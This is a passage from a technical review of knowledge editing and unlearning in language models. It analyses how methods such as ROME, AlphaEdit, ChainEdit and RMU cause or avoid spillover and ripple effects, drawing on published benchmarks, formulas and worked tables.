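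The same editor can lose four points in one test and two-thirds of the facts in another because the tests check different kinds of facts. CounterFact covers other subjects, whose keys may overlap only slightly with the edited subject's key. The facts that Huang and colleagues expect to be preserved can concern the edited subject itself. The fraction in the formula is then close to 1, so the layer's output changes about as much for these facts as for the edited one.

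CounterFact's scoring is also more lenient than that of Huang and colleagues, who required the right answer. A neighbour in CounterFact passes if "Seattle" is more probable than "Paris", even if the model answers "Tokyo". ROME's good results in 2022 were therefore real but narrow, and they give little information about what happens to the other facts about an edited subject.

### Two edits to the same subject

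A transformer's vector for a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The key at the end of "Pierre Curie" is therefore the same whether the sentence then mentions his work or his birthplace. ROME's averaging also removes most of the effect of the text before the name, so two edits to the same subject have nearly the same key.

The layer can produce only one output for one key. If an editor first changes Curie's field and then his birthplace, the second value replaces the first. The new field survives only if the search for the second value happens to preserve it, and the prompt "Pierre Curie is a" protects it only partly. Making both edits together does not solve the problem, because the least-squares fit of two values $v_1$ and $v_2$ to one key is their average, $(v_1+v_2)/2$, which may produce neither answer reliably.

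A layer can store separate values for two slightly different keys, but only with large weights, as in the two-weight memory. Huang and colleagues proved more generally that an edited layer needs larger weights the closer the keys are and the further apart their values are.

An editor can avoid the conflict by combining all the edits to a subject. It would search for a single value that makes the model state all the new facts about Curie correctly, then insert that value once. This requires knowing all the edits to a subject in advance, or searching again each time a new one arrives.

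Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers also had the most trouble keeping facts about the same subject apart. When their vectors were too short to store everything, 78% to 84% of the errors were a different fact about the right subject. The mechanism was different, though, because those networks stored facts in the subjects' vectors.

### Damage over many edits

People who maintain a model would want to edit it repeatedly, and each edit changes weights that earlier edits used. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the rank-one formula to a series of edits. After $n$ edits, the output for an unrelated key $k$ has changed by

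$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k)\,r_i$

Here $r_i$ is the correction made by edit $i$, and $p(k_i,k)$ is the same fraction as before, which depends on how much the two keys overlap. Later edits disturb earlier ones in the same way, so the oldest edits are exposed to the most interference.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, without limit. This would follow if the terms all pointed in roughly the same direction, but the overlaps they measured have both signs and average near zero. If the terms were random, the total would grow only with the square root of the number of edits, as crosstalk does. With corrections of size 1 and typical overlaps of 0.01, the change would reach 1 after 100 edits if the terms were aligned and after 10,000 if they were random. The formula allows both a quick collapse and a slow decline, so experiments are needed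 to determine which will happen.

According to Hu and colleagues, earlier work had shown that repeated editing made models unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. This happened with both ROME and MEMIT, a successor that spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. In their own test, Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME until it lost a separate set of unrelated facts, and its confidence in the right answers fell progressively. This shows that damage accumulates, but establishing that key overlap caused it would require comparing the losses of facts with high and low overlap.

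Garcia and colleagues report a similar decline in transformers trained to recall a known set of facts. When they edited 10% of the facts, the scores of existing editing methods fell as low as about 30%. A perfect score required making every edit without affecting anything else. Replacing the whole feed-forward layer with a new one built to store the revised set gave a nearly perfect score. This worked because the experimenters had a complete list of what the layer was supposed to store, which nobody has for an ordinary language model.

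### How much facts overlap

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap directly, using 128 facts that eleven language models could all complete correctly. They calculated the fraction $p$ for every pair of facts in each layer. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very high.

They call this "knowledge superposition", after the feature superposition of Elhage and colleagues, and attribute it to limited capacity. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because keys can overlap even in a layer with spare capacity. Each of these layers has thousands of hidden units, far more than 128.

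In the models' first layer, the most strongly overlapping pairs include the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose overlap was 0.98 in the smallest model and 1.00 in GPT-J. Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, made by rival companies, also reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related knowledge. But Honda's CBX motorcycle and the video game *Final Fantasy X* also overlapped, by 0.37 in GPT-2 Large, and their most obvious similarity is that both names end in X.

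The likely explanation is that these names end in the same token, since Hu and colleagues read each key at the subject's last token. In GPT-J, attention and feed-forward layers work in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives no information about earlier tokens, and names with the same last token get the same key. This would also explain why GPT-J's overlaps in that layer drop straight from 1.00 to 0.13. As Hu and colleagues point out, editing Mayakovsky's native language in the first layer would also change Bukovsky's. ROME, however, edits a middle layer, where attention has already combined the last token with the rest of the name.

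Their claim that larger models have less overlap also needs some caution. They measured overlap by kurtosis, which indicates how extreme the outliers in a set of numbers are compared with its general spread. Kurtosis did tend to rise with model size within three model families. But halving every overlap would leave the kurtosis unchanged, so it doesn't measure how large the overlaps are.

Hu and colleagues also found that most keys were nearly perpendicular after whitening, the rescaling by $C$ that the formula implies, and suggested that models tend to store facts in perpendicular directions. But whitening alone usually produces this result, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular once no direction dominates. The few very high overlaps are more informative, because they mean that an edit may hardly affect most facts and still transfer almost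 completely to a few others.

### Protecting old facts with a null space

AlphaEdit, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, replaces ROME's compromise with a stricter rule. It allows only weight changes that preserve the outputs for a large sample of existing keys. It does this by applying the projection method to a feed-forward layer, as in the bottom row of the worked example.

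Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, explain how to construct the projection. The program collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes their covariance. It splits the space of keys into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the sample uses each one. The directions the sample does not use at all form the null space. These directions are the columns of a matrix $U_0$, and the projection $P = U_0U_0^\top$ removes every other direction from a vector. Replacing the weight change $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$ therefore does not change the output for any key in the sample.

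In practice the guarantee is only approximate. A layer has thousands of directions, and 100,000 varied keys will normally use all of them at least a little. An editor restricted to completely unused directions could then make no edits, so it has to treat weakly used directions as unused, which allows small changes to the layer's outputs for those keys.

The protection also covers only what the sample represents. In the worked example, projection kept the output for (1, 0) at 1 but moved the output for (0, 1) further than ROME did. The edited key must have a component in the null space, or the edit could not change its output. Other facts about the same subject have the same key, so they are as vulnerable to the edit as they were under ROME.

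Huang and colleagues' results fit this analysis. AlphaEdit lost 71.2% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same, the highest rate of the five editors they compared. ROME and MEMIT both lost about 66%, and GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits, lost 54.5%. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) also found in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* that AlphaEdit still shifts unedited answers, especially when their internal representations resemble that of the edited fact. Null-space editing can therefore protect a model's general knowledge without protecting the facts closest to the edit.

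### Longer sequences and stricter tests

A method that makes a series of edits must also protect the earlier edits from the later ones. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, AlphaEdit penalizes changes to the outputs for previously edited keys. LangEdit, by Sun and colleagues, instead projects each new batch of edits away from the keys of all earlier batches.

The tests of LangEdit used three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. One sequence had 2,400 edits, with 400 facts in each of six languages, and another had 1,600 edits in English and Chinese. Compared with existing editors, LangEdit improved the accuracy of the edits by up to 2.2 percentage points and performance on general language tasks by up to 5.65 points. The larger gain on general tasks suggests that LangEdit's extra projection mainly reduced damage to the rest of the model.

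Sun and colleagues' mathematical guarantee of protection between batches applies to one layer at a time, but their method edits five or six neighbouring layers. Changing one layer alters the vectors that reach the next, so the keys there no longer match the ones the program recorded. Projection also uses up directions, so it cannot exactly protect more edits than there were directions left over from the original sample.

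These tests are much stricter than those of 2022. Meng and colleagues tested one edit at a time and counted it a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Sun and colleagues require the new answer to be the most probable one, even after hundreds or thousands of other edits, and also check whether the model can still answer questions about a passage and recognize paraphrases. An editor that scored near 100% on the 2022 tests may therefore be only as good as one that scored lower in 2025.

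Huang and colleagues' own editor, JNO, plans each edit before changing any weights. It gathers the facts that should change along with the edited one and the facts that should stay the same, then searches for values that work for the whole group. It limits the size of a correction more strictly when the edited key is close to one that needs protection. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO does not make the edit. Otherwise it applies the values with a projection like AlphaEdit's.

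They report improvements of at least 7% both in making the changes that should follow from an edit and in preserving the facts that should stay the same. Refusing an edit avoids disturbing other facts but leaves the outdated one in the model. A comparison with editors that attempt every request is therefore fair only if it counts each refusal as a failed edit.

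## Ripple effects: changes that should follow and changes that should not

An edit that changed one answer and nothing else would often leave a model inconsistent. If an edit changes who the model names as Britain's prime minister, it should also change who the model names as the prime minister's spouse. A good edit therefore changes the answers that depend on the edited fact and leaves the rest alone, and current methods have trouble with both.

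### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Researchers use the term "ripple effect" both for changes that should follow an edit and for changes that should not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, defined it as the set of facts that the model has to add, change or delete to describe the world after the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) focused on unwanted side effects and attributed them mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. Baser and colleagues also define ripple effects as unintended changes, and they cite Cohen and colleagues for this definition even though Cohen and colleagues meant nearly the opposite.

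It is clearer to use "spillover" only for unwanted changes, and "entailed changes" for changes in other answers that should follow if the edited fact were true. RippleBench tests the damage that unlearning does at different semantic distances, so it measures spillover, even though its name resembles that of RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built.

### One edit worked through

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship from the United States to Syria. The table sorts some related answers by whether they should change.

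| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship | US dollar | Syrian pound | Should follow |
| Citizenship of the lead actor in *Titanic* | United States | Syria | Should follow |
| DiCaprio's place of birth | Los Angeles | Los Angeles | Should stay |
| Kate Winslet's citizenship | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | Should stay |
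| DiCaprio's main language | English | English or Arabic | Disputable |
| DiCaprio's country of residence | United States | United States or Syria | Disputable |
| Whether DiCaprio is still a US citizen | Yes | Yes or no | Disputable |

The currency has to change because the new answer follows from the new fact and the fact that Syria uses the Syrian pound. The language would follow only if we also assumed that people mainly speak the language of their country of citizenship, which has many exceptions. DiCaprio's career in English-language films is evidence that he is one of them, but Qin and colleagues still count Arabic as the right answer.

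*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems with editing, including how to define the task. It also compares edited models with an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities when it gets new evidence. Such an agent would think it more likely than before that DiCaprio speaks Arabic, but not certain. A test that accepts only one answer can't measure whether a model has made this kind of revision.

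### Testing for both kinds of change

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They give its size as about 5,000 edits, but the subsets they describe add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false statements about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false statements about popular ones. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions on average. There are six types of question, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

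| Type of test | Example | What a good edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Changes the answer |
| Composition through the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession | Changes the answer |
| Composition through another subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is Carminowe | Changes the answer |
| Alias | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is Carminowe | Changes the answer |
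| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Keeps the answer |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Keeps the answer |

The last example is disputable, and Cohen and colleagues treat it in two ways. In their illustration, Prince's mother should stay the same. But one of their rules for generating questions assumes that siblings have the same mother, so the edit would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out a similar ambiguity about fathers. If an edit makes two people siblings, either could take the other's father, but they can't both do so.

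Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of the questions by hand and found all of them sound, meaning that the subject, relation and answer were of matching types. A question that made Los Angeles the sibling of a basketball player, for example, would have failed. The check did not establish that the expected answers follow from the edits.

The evaluation covered only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so ignorance of the original facts can't explain the low scores. The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the subset. These averages would be lower without the alias tests, on which every method scored at least 86.8%.

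For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table gives some of the results for LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Subjects | Type of test | ROME (%) | New fact in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Logical generalization | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Random | Relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular | Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
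| Popular | Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |

When ROME edited facts about popular subjects, it made only about a fifth of the changes that should have followed in the logical tests, and it preserved only about a fifth of the facts that should have stayed the same.

LLaMA could derive many more of the entailed answers when the new fact was in the prompt, so its weights already contained much of the knowledge needed to connect that fact with others. But prompting also disturbed 22% to 30% of the other facts about the subject, even though it changed no weights. Some spillover must therefore come from the way a model processes a new statement, so researchers can't attribute all of the spillover from weight edits to shared weights.

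Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models. The model gave its original answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, its response changed, but it declined to answer, named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. The samples apparently included facts that should not have changed, for which the original answer would have counted as a success. The share of unchanged answers is therefore probably higher among failures on facts that the edit should have changed.

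Popular subjects were much harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. The model may also have learned the old facts about popular subjects more firmly because it saw them far more often.

### Questions that need several facts

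In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested entailed changes with questions that require chaining two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. The answer should change from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing, because Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

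Zhong and colleagues kept only those original chains for which GPT-J could recall every individual fact. Before any editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the chained questions, which is the baseline for the edited models. After edits with ROME, it answered 7.4%, even though it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts and, for 84.6% of the questions, every fact in the new chain. The scoring was lenient, since Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if GPT-J answered any of them correctly.

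Prompting GPT-J to write out its reasoning raised its score after ROME edits to 19.9%, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model. Written reasoning probably helps because it names each intermediate subject. ROME attaches the new answer to the activations produced by a subject's name, so the edit can take effect once that name appears in the text.

Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a separate list. It has the model split a question into simpler ones, answer each, and check each answer against the list. MeLLo performed much better than the methods that edit the weights, and it avoids interference between stored facts because it never changes the weights.

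### Editing the consequences as well

If an edit doesn't change the facts that follow from it, an editing program can change them separately. Dong and colleagues' ChainEdit does this with general rules, such as the rule that the first lady is the president's spouse. If an edit makes Donald Trump president, the program uses this rule to query the model for Trump's spouse. It then makes "Melania Trump" the new answer for the first lady, along with the original edit.

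To find such rules, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often link the same pairs of entities as a single relation does. They found 3,120 candidates, asked the language model how generally each one held, and kept about 180.

ChainEdit raised MEMIT's logical generalization score on Llama-3-8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because a derived fact often has the same subject as the original fact and therefore nearly the same key. A version of MEMIT that merges edits to the same subject kept the success rate at 98.2%.

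Dong and colleagues also ran the test on only the questions whose linking facts the model already knew. The merged version of MEMIT still scored only 19.5% on these questions without ChainEdit, compared with 71.0% with it. Putting the linking facts in the prompt raised the 19.5% to only 33.1%. Missing knowledge of the linking facts therefore explains little of the failure. The 71.0% may overstate how well ChainEdit would work in general, because they searched for rules about the same relations that RippleEdits covers.

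ChainEdit works out the consequences of an edit and then writes each one as another edit, so its success doesn't mean that consequences spread through the weights by themselves.

In later tests by Huang and colleagues, MEMIT scored 58.3% for logical generalization on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, far above the 18.6% that Dong and colleagues found. The score was probably higher because Huang and colleagues had every editor change the related facts as well as the requested one. Their figures therefore measure how well an editor inserts consequences that someone has already worked out.

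The joint-neighbourhood method, JNO, still did better than its rivals under these conditions. On the same model, it scored 72.1% for logical generalization and 72.4% for relation specificity, while the best competing scores were 63.1% and 58.7%. JNO refused about 4% of the requests, but these scores include the refused requests.

Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the limit on corrections close to protected facts lowered relation specificity by 16 points but logical generalization by only about one. Removing the part that coordinates the facts that should change lowered logical generalization by 11 points and relation specificity by four. Reducing spillover and making the entailed changes are therefore partly separate problems.

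### Predicting which answers will move

The formula for a small training step suggests that overlap should predict which answers move. Qin and colleagues tested a version of this idea. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, each with a question $q$ and an original answer $a$, they calculated

$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$

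Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to an answer. The cosine is the overlap of the two facts divided by the product of their gradients' lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how well the models handled the entailed changes, for example by how much the edit raised the log-probability of the right new answer. The correlation with gradient similarity was as high as 0.85. However, the data formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within either cluster.

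They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, and they take this as confirmation that the measure is relevant specifically to entailed changes. But nothing in the weights marks which answers ought to change, so if overlap alone determined the shifts, the measure should have predicted shifts in these facts too. One possible reason it didn't is that it compares gradients, which describe small steps, while ROME makes a large change to a single layer without following the gradient.

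Baser and colleagues use a measure called CLaRE to predict the risk that an edit to one fact will disturb another. They run each fact's prompt through the model and take the vector at the subject's last token, in a layer about a third of the way through the network. This is the last of the layers that causal tracing associates with recalling facts. The predicted risk is the cosine of the two facts' vectors. CLaRE requires no gradients, so it was 2.7 times faster than gradient similarity and stored only a few kilobytes per fact instead of many gigabytes.

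Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE and gradient similarity on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, with five editors. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the observed shifts, was between 0.70 and 0.92 for CLaRE and between 0.31 and 0.69 for gradient similarity. Shifts were small when the cosine was below about 0.7 and grew sharply above it.

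These correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of shifts under one of the editors. Their results are also somewhat inconsistent. For Llama-3, the main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the shift in the model's output scores, but a later analysis of what appears to be the same layer, measure and set of pairs gives 0.62 to 0.71.

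A high cosine between two facts indicates a risk that changing one will damage the other, but many such pairs are not damaged. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a cosine of 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London barely affected the model's answer for Sweden. CLaRE predicts the size of a shift, but not whether it is an improvement.

CLaRE also can't predict which answers an edit will change when the prompts begin with the same name. The prompts "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in" have the same vector at the end of his name, for the same reason that two edits to Pierre Curie share a key. CLaRE therefore gives this pair, like any other such pair, the maximum similarity of 1.

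### Overlap does not follow logic

If facts overlapped in the weights exactly as much as they were logically connected, an edit would change the answers it entails and no others. In practice, a single edit can fail to change some entailed answers and also change unrelated ones. Fixing both problems would require a different pattern of overlap, because raising or lowering the overlap of all facts together would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

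Qin and colleagues studied three errors in which the overlap between gradients did not match the logical relation between statements. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" for both. When asked about his language, models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was again more similar to that of the edit. In a bilingual model, edits in one language often failed to carry over to the other, because the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity close to zero.

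Qin and colleagues summarize all three errors as cases of low similarity. That summary fits the bilingual model but not the negated statement, which had high similarity and changed when it should not have.

Baser and colleagues found that many facts with no obvious connection have similar activations. In GPT-J, the activations for Kate Winslet's citizenship had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those for 1,257 of the 11,427 facts examined. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Because these figures measure activations, they are only indirect evidence about shared weights.

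The pattern of overlap probably reflects what helps a model predict text. The words that follow "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" are nearly all names of countries, so similar processing works well for both. The correlation for entailed changes indicates that overlap is still far from random. Overlap can also support sensible guesses that don't follow logically, such as that gorillas like onions because chimpanzees do.

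A person who came to believe that DiCaprio was Syrian would normally draw at least the obvious conclusions, and holists about belief consider such inferential connections part of having the belief.

### Does the fault lie in the editing method?

Some of these failures may come from how an edit is written rather than from how the model stored the original fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. After an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model might be asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The question doesn't name the building, so the model has to identify it in its early layers. If the edited layer comes before that point, the edit has nothing to act on. An edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building must instead take effect early enough for later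 layers to find the tower's country.

He and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths, then asked it two-step questions that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They also edited the same fact six times, each time starting from the original model and changing a different layer, and combined the results. The right-hand column gives the score on CounterFact's prompts about neighbours.

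| Layers edited | Two-step questions correct, first fact edited (%) | Two-step questions correct, second fact edited (%) | Old answer preferred for neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Editing six layers instead of only layer 5 made the model ten times as likely to use a changed second fact correctly. The weights of the unedited layers were the same in these experiments, so the earlier failures were largely due to where the edit was made. The average over both kinds of question rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, entirely because of the gain for second facts.

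Writing the fact into six layers made more of its consequences follow, but it also caused severe spillover, with the new answer spreading to subjects that the edit did not concern. The model's text also became much more repetitive. Each of the six edits was strong enough to produce the new answer by itself, so together they probably overwhelmed other information in the model's activations.

Methods outside the ROME family also fail. Dong and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which train on the new fact by gradient descent and do not single out a key for the subject. Without ChainEdit's rules, these two methods and the two versions of MEMIT all scored between 16.5% and 22.3% for logical generalization on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

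All four methods used only the new fact, whereas a model originally learns about a person's citizenship from many texts, some of which also mention the person's passport, taxes or national team. The poor results might reflect this narrow training rather than how the model stored the original facts. A better test would train a model on varied texts that mention the new fact and some of its consequences, then ask about consequences that the texts left out.

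## Collateral damage when a model is made to unlearn

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping the rest, called the retain set. An edit, by contrast, replaces an old answer with a new one. A developer might use unlearning because someone has asked to have their data deleted under European privacy law, or because the model contains too much information about biological weapons. A forget set can cover an entire field, so unlearning can disturb far more than a single edit does.

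### What a model should lose

The surest way to remove data (the "forget set") from a model is to train a new model without it. This is usually too expensive, but the retrained model is still the natural standard for judging cheaper methods, because it shows which losses to expect when the data is absent. A model that had never seen any text about anthrax would probably know a little less about vaccines too, so the same loss after unlearning does not count as collateral damage. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge meant to be retained, beyond what retraining without the forget set would cause.

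Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured the difference in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They deleted half of the training photographs of couches. A network retrained without those photographs still recognized 47.4% of them, because it had learned about couches from the other half. Unlearning that reduced this figure to zero would also have removed some of what the network learned from the photographs that were kept.

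That conclusion depends on the purpose of unlearning. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, point out that privacy work usually tries to imitate the retrained model, while other work tries to make the model perform as badly as possible on the forget set, for instance because its content is offensive. They adopt the second aim, under which a score of zero on the deleted couches would be a success. Under either aim, the model should keep its knowledge of the retain set.

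Most tests of unlearning in language models compare the unlearned model with the original, because retraining a model without the forget set takes a lot of compute. They therefore count every loss as damage, including losses that retraining would also have caused. The error is probably largest for knowledge closely related to the forget set.

### Gradient ascent on a single item

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the error on the forget set. Dolgova and Stich worked out how this affects other items in linear regression, which amounts to a linear memory with noisy targets and more items than weights. Such a memory can't fit every item exactly, so a small error remains on each.

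Let $x_f$ be the deleted item's input, $x_q$ a retained item's input, and $r_f$ the deleted item's error (its output minus its target). Each step of gradient ascent on the squared error adds $2\eta\,r_f\,x_f$ to the weights. This multiplies the deleted item's error by $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, so the error grows exponentially. It also moves the retained item's output by $2\eta\,r_f\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$, in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs.

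After $T$ steps, the retained item's expected squared error exceeds its error under retraining by approximately

$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\left(\dfrac{(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^2\sigma^2$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. The approximation improves as the number of items grows. For inputs of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives these values:

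| Overlap with the deleted item | Extra squared error after 10 steps | Extra squared error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 σ² | 21 σ² |
| 0.4 | 0.41 σ² | 5.2 σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.025 σ² | 0.33 σ² |

A retained item's squared error starts at about $\sigma^2$, so ten steps multiply it by about 2.6 if the overlap is 0.8 but hardly change it if the overlap is 0.1. Damage is concentrated on the deleted item's neighbours because it is proportional to the square of the overlap.

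Squaring also removes the sign of the overlap. In the general formula for a training step, that sign helps determine whether a change harms or helps another item. Here the deleted item's error is mostly noise, almost unrelated to the retained item's error, so moving the retained output in either direction makes it worse on average. One item among many has little influence on the solution, so retraining without it would hardly have moved the retained output, and nearly all the movement is therefore collateral damage.

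The table also shows why gradient ascent needs a stopping rule. Another ten steps increase the damage about thirteenfold, and the squared error has no upper limit.

### Why practising the retained items is not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep training on the retained items. Dolgova and Stich analyzed a method that trains the model on the right answers to these items and on random answers to the forget set. Assuming a model with at least as many weights as items, they found that this method could restore every retained training item while leaving unseen items wrong.

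A memory with two weights can illustrate this. Its output is a score for a yes-or-no question, where 0 means even odds. Suppose the only retained item has the input (1, 0) and a score of 2. Retraining on that item alone gives the weights (2, 0), if we choose the smallest weights that fit. The forgotten item's input, (0.6, 0.8), resembles the retained one, so the retrained memory would give it a score of 1.2. Training on random answers for the forgotten item pushes its score to 0 instead, because half of those answers are "yes". The weights that give the forgotten item 0 and keep the retained item at 2 are (2, −1.5).

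| Item | Input | Score after retraining | Score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Forgotten | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unseen neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.7 |

A test on the retained item would show no damage, but the unseen neighbour has lost more than half its score. More training on the retained item can't help, because its error is already zero. The damage comes from setting the forgotten item's target to 0, which is not the answer a retrained memory would give.

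Dolgova and Stich found damage close to the forget set in real images too. When they made a handwritten-digit classifier unlearn the 9s, accuracy fell most for the digits whose representations were closest to those of the 9s. The next table gives results for the deleted couches, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All retained photographs (%) | Retained couches (%) | Deleted couches (%) | New couches (%) |
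|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, the network stopped recognizing a third of the couch photographs it was meant to retain, and it recognized the retained couches slightly less often than the deleted ones. It had become worse at recognizing couches in general, not just those in the deleted photographs. The first column of results barely shows this damage because couches are only one class in a hundred.

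Dolgova and Stich's own method, the "local teacher", trains a small network on the retained photographs most similar to the deleted ones, then uses that network's outputs instead of random labels as targets for the deleted ones. This approximates the outputs of a retrained network in about a seventh of the time that retraining took. When the small network was trained on randomly chosen photographs instead, the large one correctly classified only 20.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% after retraining. The choice of target therefore matters, as the analysis predicts. On new couches, however, the local teacher fell 6.6 points short of retraining, a larger gap than with random labels.

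### Two methods for language models

Language models need some protection for retained text, so gradient ascent usually comes with a retain term. Each step draws one batch of forget text and one of retain text, computes the usual training error for both, and moves the weights to reduce

$E_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\,E_{\text{forget}}$

The minus sign makes the error on the forget text rise, and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts against retention.

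The error on a token is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push on the token's score is also strongest when the probability is low, so much of the update in plain gradient ascent goes to tokens the model has already forgotten. Weighted gradient ascent reduces this by multiplying each token's error by a small power of its probability. With a power of 0.1, a token with probability 0.9 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with probability 0.001 keeps half.

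The retain term does not always help much. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, scored how much of the right answer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave for facts it was meant to forget and for neighbouring facts. Plain gradient ascent lowered the score on the target facts from 76.9 to 68.4 and the score on the neighbours almost as much, from 87.6 to 79.8. With a retain term added, the neighbours' score still fell to 81.4, for about the same amount of forgetting.

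Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The experimenter picks a layer and a random direction $u$. Training then changes a few feed-forward layers to reduce

$\|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$

Here $h$ is the activity at the chosen layer and $h_0$ is the activity there before unlearning. The first term drives the activity for forget text $x_f$ towards a meaningless target of size $c$, so that later layers receive nothing useful. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activity for retain text $x_r$ close to its original value. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite target, so its forget term stops driving changes once the activity reaches that target.

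If a retained passage and a forget passage produce nearly the same input to the edited layers, RMU has the same difficulty as a model editor with two similar keys. RMU also leaves the later layers unchanged, so a model that fails to answer may still hold the knowledge, as relearning tests can show.

### How damage falls with distance

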